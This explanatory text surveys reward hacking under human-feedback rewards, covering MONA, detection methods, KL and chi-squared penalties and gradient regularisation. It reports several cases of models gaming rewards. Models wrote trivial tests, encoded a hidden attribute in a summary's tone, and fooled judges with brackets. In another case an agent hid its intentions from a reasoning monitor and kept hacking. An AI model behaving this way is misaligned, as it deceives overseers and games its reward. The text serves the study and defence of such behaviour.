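Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In MONA, no later reward affects the agent's choice of action, which keeps the agent from setting up a reward that it will collect later, and the agent relies on the overseer for foresight. Earlier researchers had trained short-sighted agents on live praise to avoid positive cycles.

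In one programming experiment, a language model first wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded in the first step for valid and correct tests, even if they covered very little. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, but the code that follows earns 1 on trivial tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total rewards, 1.9 and 1.5, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests is reinforced only by the first step's reward, which is the same for both, so the model has no incentive to write trivial tests over thorough ones.

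The experiment turned out much like this. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In a second test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing nationality.

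This protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers calculated approval by passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the frozen copy to make higher-scoring decisions. MONA therefore requires overseers to judge whether a plan looks good before they know how it turns out. Other researchers have proposed the opposite remedy for sycophancy, showing people the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it. This may expose bad advice, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step strategies.

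MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer's current judgement. It would not stop a model from flattering a user or defending a wrong answer in a single response, which covers most of the behaviour that Wen et al. and Williams et al. observed. It could remove the incentive to talk someone into smoking to get better ratings later, as long as those ratings did not affect whether the advice was approved.

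As with live praise, short-sighted training makes an agent less capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, once made a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could learn such a move. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most reward hacking. Designers also have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate, since MONA doesn't protect against harm within a single step.

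It is still unclear how well MONA works with imperfect approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied the third of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, whereas MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced perfect approval with predictions from trained classifiers. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little either to hack the reward or to do the intended task.

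## Detecting that the feedback term is being exploited

An agent's combined reward can rise because the agent is exploiting the human-feedback term or because it is getting better at its task. To distinguish these, developers have to look at each term separately and compare the feedback term with evidence not used in training.

### Logging each term

Suppose a team trains a coding assistant with a feedback weight of λ = 0.2. Every 100 steps, people with no other role in the training give a sample of its work a score out of five.

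| Step | Task reward | H | Combined reward | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 2.8 | 1.13 | 3.7 |

The combined reward rises at every checkpoint, but the task reward peaks at step 100 and ends below where it began. Between steps 200 and 300, the assistant loses 0.07 of task reward and gains 0.2 through H.

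The basic warning sign is that predicted approval improves while people's actual opinions do not. Here, H rises by 1.8 points after step 100 while the independent ratings stay flat. The falling task reward doesn't prove exploitation by itself, since the designers may have wanted to give up some passed tests for clearer reports, but in that case the ratings should have gone up.

Ratings can also look flat because there are too few of them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, a team that collects 50 per checkpoint has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.56 stars. Detecting a change of 0.1 stars as reliably would take about 1,570 ratings per checkpoint.

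The log should contain the raw rewards, because GRPO's normalised advantages average zero in every group and can't show a trend. It should also record how many groups have the same task reward for every run, since H alone determines the update in those groups. Cursor's experience with invalid tool calls showed that the log should count discarded runs too.

### Judges outside the training loop

A held-out judge is a reward model or language model that scores the agent's responses but doesn't contribute to its reward. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to compare a model's responses during training with those of the starting model. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. When the researchers trained against an ordinary reward model, the trained model's win rate fell markedly late in training.

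A held-out judge can still miss the same flaws as the reward model, especially if both learned from the same comparisons. Han and colleagues suggest using P[Love], Meta's model of heart reactions, to block releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. But if a chatbot was trained on P[Love], the P[Love] check would only measure the same reward again.

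Repeated use also makes a held-out judge less reliable. A team that saves 20 checkpoints and releases the one the judge scores highest is selecting partly for the judge's errors, much as best-of-n sampling does. One solution is to keep a separate judge for the final check.

Expert reviewers can notice problems that no one has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but they can miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears in 1% of replies, a reviewer who reads 50 random replies has about a 40% chance of seeing it. Reading the replies with the highest H should improve the odds, although the team would still need a random sample to estimate how common the exploit is. Experts may also be persuadable, as the time-pressed judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments were.

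Outcomes measured later, such as whether code survives or users return, are harder to influence with a single pleasing reply, but they are slow to measure and difficult to trace to a cause. Meta's retention measure took two weeks. A product that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's does, would go through about 67 updates in that time. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than reactions to individual messages. Retention can also share the bias of users' ratings, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o.

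### Counting behaviours

When developers suspect a particular exploit, they can count it. One example is the rise in Meta's "bye" rate from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses. The number of replies needed from each version to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For "bye", the formula gives

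n = 7.84 × (0.00715 + 0.02722) / 0.0208² ≈ 620

The same calculation for Meta's other published rates gives:

| What changed | Weight on hearts | Rates | Replies per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with "bye" | 0.3 | 0.72% to 2.8% | 620 |
| Responses with "bye" | 0.1 | 0.72% to 2.0% | 1,280 |
| Heart reactions | 0.3 | 0.1% to 0.128% | 228,000 |
| Heart reactions | 0.1 | 0.1% to 0.1097% | 1.75 million |

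Meta could therefore have detected the farewells with less than a hundredth of the data it needed to detect the gain in hearts. It could also have done so before any user saw the new version, by generating replies to stored conversations, whereas measuring hearts requires a live test. With a million prompts per version, Meta's test had only about a 56% chance of detecting the smaller gain. The test did detect that gain, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from less than 1% to almost 19%.

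The formula assumes that replies are independent. A chatbot that says goodbye at every turn of one conversation violates this assumption, so sampling one reply per conversation is safer. The formula is also approximate for rare events. A sample of 620 baseline replies would contain only four or five goodbyes, and a standard correction for such small counts raises the required sample size to about 720.

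A team that tracks 100 unrelated phrases, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should also expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by 100 solves this, and raises the number of replies needed to detect the change in "bye" from 620 to only about 1,480. Counting therefore takes relatively few replies, but the team has to know which phrases to count.

Meta's researchers had made sure that P[Love] had little correlation with response length, the most obvious candidate for exploitation, and average length then changed by only 1–2%. They found the change in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Han and colleagues say this approach doesn't scale and misses finer changes. They also say hearts are harder to interpret than most rewards because users define what earns one.

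Other methods can help developers decide what to count. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes SEAL, which uses linear regression to estimate how much features such as positive sentiment add to a reward model's score. Developers can run it before training, but it covers only the features they have listed. The survey also describes showing a language model several of an agent's runs together, some normal and some possibly hacked. The model then caught subtle exploits that it had missed when judging runs one at a time. A habit such as putting "galactic" in every story should also be easier to spot across several runs.

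### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

A more general approach is to measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved from that of a trusted policy. Wang and colleagues trace one version to work by Pan and colleagues in 2022, which compared the two policies' actions to catch sudden shifts into reward hacking. The score was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the two policies' action probabilities, and m is their average. The divergence is zero for identical policies and at most log 2, or about 0.69.

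Suppose a trusted coding agent edits files in 80% of its turns, asks questions in 10% and does something else in 10%. A new version edits files in 50%, asks questions in 40% and does something else in 10%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions is about 0.066 nats. A sensible threshold would be somewhat above the divergence between pairs of versions the developers already trust, because acceptable versions differ by that much. A lower threshold would raise more false alarms.

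However, the score would also be 0.066 if the agent had moved in the opposite direction, from asking too many questions to asking the right number, so someone still has to decide whether a detected change is bad.

A policy can also exploit a reward while staying close to the reference policy. Developers routinely track KL divergence between the two, but Wang and colleagues point out that this measure treats all changes alike, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL divergence. In the farewells example, raising the rate of "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would require a divergence of only about 0.017 if every prompt had the same initial rate. By comparison, the true reward in the worked over-optimisation curve peaked at a divergence of 20.

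### Outliers inside the reward model

Another family of detectors looks for responses that produce unusual patterns inside the reward model. The best developed is InfoRM, whose reward model passes each response through a narrow layer that should keep only the information relevant to people's preferences. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X is the input, S is its representation in the narrow layer and Y is the annotator's choice. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets how strongly training discards information that doesn't help predict the choice.

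Miao and colleagues' first version, from 2024, flagged extreme outliers with a cluster separation index. The 2025 version replaces this with a statistical test. The detector records the representations of responses from the starting model and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For each response s from the trained policy, it then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

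This measures distance relative to how much the starting model's responses normally vary in each direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean along the first has d² = 4, while one 0.4 units away along the second has d² = 16. If the starting responses follow a bell curve in both dimensions, 13.5% of them would be at least as extreme as the first response, and 0.03% would be at least as extreme as the second. The detector flags anything below 1%, so it flags only the second.

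The overall score is the share of the policy's responses that the detector flags. The detector should wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary responses. The real figure may be higher, because the researchers first remove the most unusual starting responses to make the rest fit a bell curve, which narrows the range that counts as normal.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models and 15 datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. To check that these outliers were hacks, they had GPT-4 label as hacked any response that was excessively cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. The labelled responses lay much further from the mean than normal ones. Ordinary distance and cosine similarity did not clearly separate the two groups. Outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacks, so developers would need to train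 an InfoRM model to use the test.

The evidence is strongest for familiar exploits, since GPT-4 looked for patterns that researchers had already described. It is weaker for new ones, which are the main reason to want a general detector. The test also examines each response separately, so it could miss a habit that spreads without making any single response strange. An ordinary farewell, for example, may not look unusual, because the starting model sometimes said goodbye too. The detector could also raise a false alarm when the model learns a useful new skill.

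Wang and colleagues' survey describes several alternatives. Adversarial reward auditing trains a second network to separate genuine from exploitative responses using the reward model's internal representations. Another method monitors the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which dropped sharply during reward hacking as the policy ignored the user's input and fell back on a high-scoring template. This check takes little compute, but it would miss an exploit tailored to the user, such as personal flattery. The survey compares 13 kinds of detector by scope and by the access and compute they need, but not by accuracy.

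### Disagreement between reward models

Developers who already have several reward models can use disagreement among the models as a warning of exploitation. For each response, they can shift each model's ratings to average zero across responses, then take the standard deviation of the models' ratings. A natural threshold is the level that only 1% of trusted responses exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on similar responses.

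In the earlier example of three bug-fix reports, the standard deviation is about 1.6 for the report with the odd phrase, and 0.1 for both the accurate report and the padded one. Disagreement therefore misses shortcuts that all the models share, just as a pessimistic ensemble does.

### What a detector's accuracy figures mean

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report the most detailed accuracy figures in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They combined six detectors and tested them on agents in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that were hacks, and recall is the share of hacks the detectors flagged.

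| Detector | Input | Flags an episode when | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy to true reward | Divergence from the normal ratio exceeds 0.3 | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Reward tampering | Ten statistics of the reward signal | Anomaly score is above the 90th percentile | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation of proxy and true reward | Correlation drops by more than 0.5 | 78.9% | 83.4% |
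| Objective misalignment | Sequences of three actions | Sequences are over two standard deviations more surprising than normal | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Exploitation patterns | Performance scores | Score is over three interquartile ranges outside the middle half | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Wireheading | Checksums and system calls | Reward calculation changes unexpectedly | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| All six | | | 78.4% | 81.7% |

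Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3%. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the labels are good evidence of what specialists consider hacking in these environments. But Shihab and colleagues chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for new environments. They also built three of the environments to elicit hacking. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so each counted as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to calculate accuracy.

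Two of the detectors need the true reward, which is a bigger limitation for human feedback. In a game, researchers can define the true objective and calculate it in every episode, but with a chatbot they usually can't. Removing either of these detectors lowered the combined F1 score, an average of precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.76, more than removing any other detector did. A general-purpose anomaly detector that learned from sequences of states, actions and rewards had 72.4% precision and 67.1% recall, which may be closer to what is possible without a true reward. None of the three groups of standard environments used human approval as a reward.

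Precision also depends on how common hacking is. The published figures imply about 375 correct flags and 103 false alarms, so the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of clean episodes. If recall and this false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1% of episodes were hacked, 10,000 episodes would produce 82 correct flags and about 600 false alarms. Precision would fall from 78.4% to about 12%. Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold could increase precision on their data to 85–90%, but would reduce recall to 65–70%.

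There is also some doubt about which method produced the figures. In a retitled version of the study, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) attribute the same precision and recall, on the same number of labelled episodes, to a stress test. Two different methods would be unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures. The stress test may be the old detectors under a new name, but the figures shouldn't count as two independent results.

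Stress-testing is a sensible way to check a reward model. Developers alter a response's style while keeping its meaning, then damage its content, and compare how much each change moves the score. If a cheerful sign-off raises a bug-fix report's score by 0.5, while deleting the explanation of the bug lowers it by only 0.1, a policy trained on that reward model would earn more reward for adding the sign-off than for including the explanation. Like a behaviour count, the test depends on someone choosing the right changes to try.

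In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, 67% of hacking emerged gradually, 24% emerged suddenly, and the rest was intermittent. A detector that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss a gradual change, so it should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed early version.

### Reading what the agent writes

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor that reasoning too. Wang and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacking more effectively than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, the agent learned to hide its intentions and went on hacking. The same risk applies to any detector whose score feeds back into training. InfoRM's outlier count, for example, is weaker evidence when training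 has also penalised distance from the starting responses.

Another approach is to ask the model for a separate report after it finishes a task, and to reward the report only for honesty. This could reveal a deliberate workaround in code, but it seems less likely to reveal a habit such as saying goodbye too often, since a model may have no record of why training made that habit more common.

### Removing the term and retraining

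Most of these methods can show that behaviour has changed, but not that the feedback term caused the change. The most direct test is an ablation that removes or reweights the term. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and farewells increased each time that weight was raised. This is much stronger evidence that hearts were responsible than a before-and-after comparison would have been.

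Such tests take a lot of compute. Each of Meta's training runs took 256 high-end processors one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. Meta also compared only one model at each weight. Testing each version on a million prompts measures the differences between those three models precisely, but it doesn't show how much two models trained with the same weight would differ by chance. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show this, but it would take several times as much compute.

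Han and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed amount of optimisation, training for hearts leaves less for helpfulness. The lower helpfulness scores in the run with the feedback term might therefore reflect less training on helpfulness rather than exploitation of hearts. Developers could distinguish the two explanations with a third run that keeps the term but shuffles its scores among the responses to each prompt. If helpfulness fell just as far with shuffled scores, the lost training would explain the decline. If farewells increased only with the real scores, the hearts themselves would explain that increase.

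A preliminary test takes less compute because it needs no retraining. Developers can take groups of responses saved during training, recalculate their rewards with λ set to zero, and read the cases in which a different response scores highest. If most of the responses that win only because of H are clearer or kinder, the term is probably working as intended. If many are goodbyes to people who have just said hello, the developers have found a specific fault whose frequency they can measure. The test covers only responses the agent already gives, so they would need to repeat it as training continues.

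## Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy

Detection helps only with exploits that have already appeared. A penalty for moving away from a trusted policy can also hold back exploits that nobody has noticed, because it makes behaviour costly if the trusted policy rarely produces it. The standard version is a KL penalty, which changes the goal of training to

maximise E[R_task + λH] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

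The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of a response but spread the penalty over its tokens. At each token they subtract the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained and reference policies, multiplied by β, the strength of the penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let R(y) be the combined reward of response y to a given prompt. The objective for that prompt is

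Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*. For a combined reward, this means

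π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((R_task(y) + λH(y)) / β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a larger β makes the evidence count for less.

The pressure on the human-feedback term H is therefore λ/β. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, each extra point of H multiplies a behaviour's odds by e², or about 7.4. If a flattering sign-off earns three more points of H than a plain one, all else being equal, its odds are multiplied by e⁶, or about 403. If the reference policy flattered in 0.1% of outputs, the optimal policy does so in about 29%. At that frequency, the extra penalty on a flattering response, compared with a plain one, equals the 0.3 of extra reward it earns, so flattering more often would not increase the reward net of the penalty.

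The next table compares the flattery with a useful debugging habit that also raises the combined reward by 0.3, but through the task reward. The reference policy already uses this habit in 10% of outputs.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattery, from 0.1% | Debugging habit, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 162,755 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 29% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 33% |

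A stronger penalty slows both the exploit and the useful change, but doesn't remove the exploit. Flattery ends up rarer than the debugging habit here only because it started out rarer. If the debugging habit had started out rarer instead, the penalty would hold it back and let flattery become more common.

Halving λ is more selective than doubling β. Either change cuts the flattery to 2%, but with λ halved the debugging habit still reaches 98%. These figures assume that training follows the stated weight. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate the objective above. When every response in a GRPO group passes or every response fails, standardisation replaces the pressure λ/β with roughly 1/(β · std(H)). At β = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the pressure is roughly 80 instead of 2.

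*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward itself. The paper also notes that some large training runs now succeed without a KL penalty. The runs it describes trained reasoning, at least one of them with rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence on whether a policy trained on predicted approval needs the penalty. Miao and colleagues keep a penalty but apply it to distance inside their InfoRM reward model instead of to token probabilities, which gives the policy more freedom to change.

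### Errors too large for a KL penalty

The flattery was worth only three points of H, but if a few responses can earn enormous scores by mistake, a policy can gain a lot from them while its KL divergence from the trusted policy stays small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx), as it does for a power law but not for a normal distribution.

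Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A trained policy could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so responses with rewards above t add about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the average reward, whatever t is.

| t | Chance under reference policy | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
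|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses are still typical of the reference policy, so the average true reward barely changes unless the true reward is heavy-tailed too. If the proxy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 would allow a gain of at most 0.02. Reducing the feedback weight doesn't remove the problem in theory, because a heavy-tailed error multiplied by 0.01 is still heavy-tailed.

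The theorem requires the proxy to be heavy-tailed under the reference policy and to have a finite mean. It proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the last row, the reference policy would produce one of the extreme responses only about once in 10¹⁸ responses. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy at its limit can still gain by making rare hacks more extreme and letting ordinary responses get worse.

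Two real reward models were tested for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with seven billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify.

The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest that catastrophic failure is unlikely for these reward models, although a stronger search, such as training a policy, might find worse errors.

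Light-tailed errors alone do not make a KL penalty safe, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall during optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are not independent of the true reward.

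One of their examples shows how this can happen. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of average. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but among responses that score above 6, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. A model of human approval could have a similar weakness if it scored outstanding and terrible answers accurately but often scored fluent, ordinary ones wrongly.

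### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the trained policy's outputs, while the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref). When flattery rises from 0.1% to 29% of outputs, its probability becomes 288 times as high. Each flattering output then counts as log 288, or 5.7, in the KL average and as 287 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

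The Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as the member of order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, which included attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward better aligned than KL did.

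Laidlaw and colleagues reach the chi-squared penalty from their definition of reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the base policy's. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

To prove this, let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, standardised under the base policy. Under that policy, P − rT has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy can change the average of P − rT by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

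Suppose r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9. Up to 0.6 of that 0.9 could be false, so the true gain is at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If r were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the guaranteed gain would fall to 0.07. If the proxy gain were only 0.5 at r = 0.8, the bound would be negative, so the true reward might have fallen.

### Where the agent ends up

The χ² in this bound compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A typical KL penalty compares only action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated diabetes patient and a proxy that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove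 that no penalty based on a standard divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt. They differ for a coding agent that runs commands, because a small change in one command can lead to a very different project state many turns later.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the base policy's states and actions from the trained policy's. The network's output estimates how much more often each state and action occurs under the trained policy than under the base policy, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

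They compared the penalties in several environments. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained without a penalty stopped a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which let motorway traffic move fast while the cars behind it waited. The pandemic policy set lockdown levels, and its proxy reward left out their political cost. In the language test, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a reward model with 70 million, and used a reward model with eight billion to provide the true reward. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

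| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the pandemic and glucose tests, the ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse seen without a penalty but did not really improve on the base policy. Its median glucose result was slightly worse than the base policy's, so it did not fully prevent hacking there. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement for glucose and much less for the pandemic. Its advantage comes partly from comparing states, since a KL penalty on visited states scored −10.24 in the pandemic test, better than any chi-squared version.

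In the language test, the main advantage of the chi-squared penalty over KL was that its results were more consistent. GPT-4o-mini preferred the median model trained with chi-squared to the base model in 52.8% of comparisons, compared with 51.5% for the median model trained with KL. The five chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the five KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%.

### What designers need to know to set the penalty

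Based on the bound, designers could subtract σ√(1 − r²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. They can measure σ by running the base policy, but to estimate r they also need trustworthy judgements of a sample of its behaviour. If a reward model's mean squared error on that sample is a fifth of the variance in true reward, r is at least 0.8. With a combined reward, r describes the whole sum, so designers would have to estimate it again whenever they changed λ. If the people judging the sample share users' weakness for flattery, the estimate of r will be too high and the penalty too small.

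The penalty's strength matters a good deal. In the traffic test, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose test, a penalty at five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strengths by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do, so the table shows what well-set penalties can achieve.

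The guarantee also excludes any policy that does something the base policy never does, even something useful. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound. An agent that maximises the bound in these cases avoids hacking but may learn nothing.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow for uncertainty about the true reward by training against the worst one compatible with a given r. Their guarantee is

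true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.46. In tests across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Designers still have to choose r, and a lower value makes training more cautious.

### Gradient regularisation

A policy may have to move a long way from its starting point to learn something useful. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore penalise sensitivity instead of distance. If J is the average proxy reward, training maximises

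J − g · ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J measures how much J would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and g is the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one maths experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

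The argument for this penalty assumes that responses with similar meanings deserve similar rewards. If adding a few brackets to an answer sharply raises its score, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Such errors are less common in flat regions of the proxy reward, where small changes to a response barely affect its score. The formal proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, so support for using the penalty on language models comes mostly from the experiments.

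In the table, the instruction results are win rates against reference answers, and the maths results are accuracies on school-level problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Test | Start | No penalty | KL | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
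| Maths with a model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths with fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew sharply as this hacking began, so developers might also use it as a warning sign. The tests with fixed rules most resemble a combined reward, because they added a score for correct formatting to a score for correct answers. The unpenalised 0.5B model concentrated on formatting, which was easier. With the gradient penalty, its formatting was slightly worse but it solved more problems, whereas with the KL penalty it did worse at maths than with no penalty.

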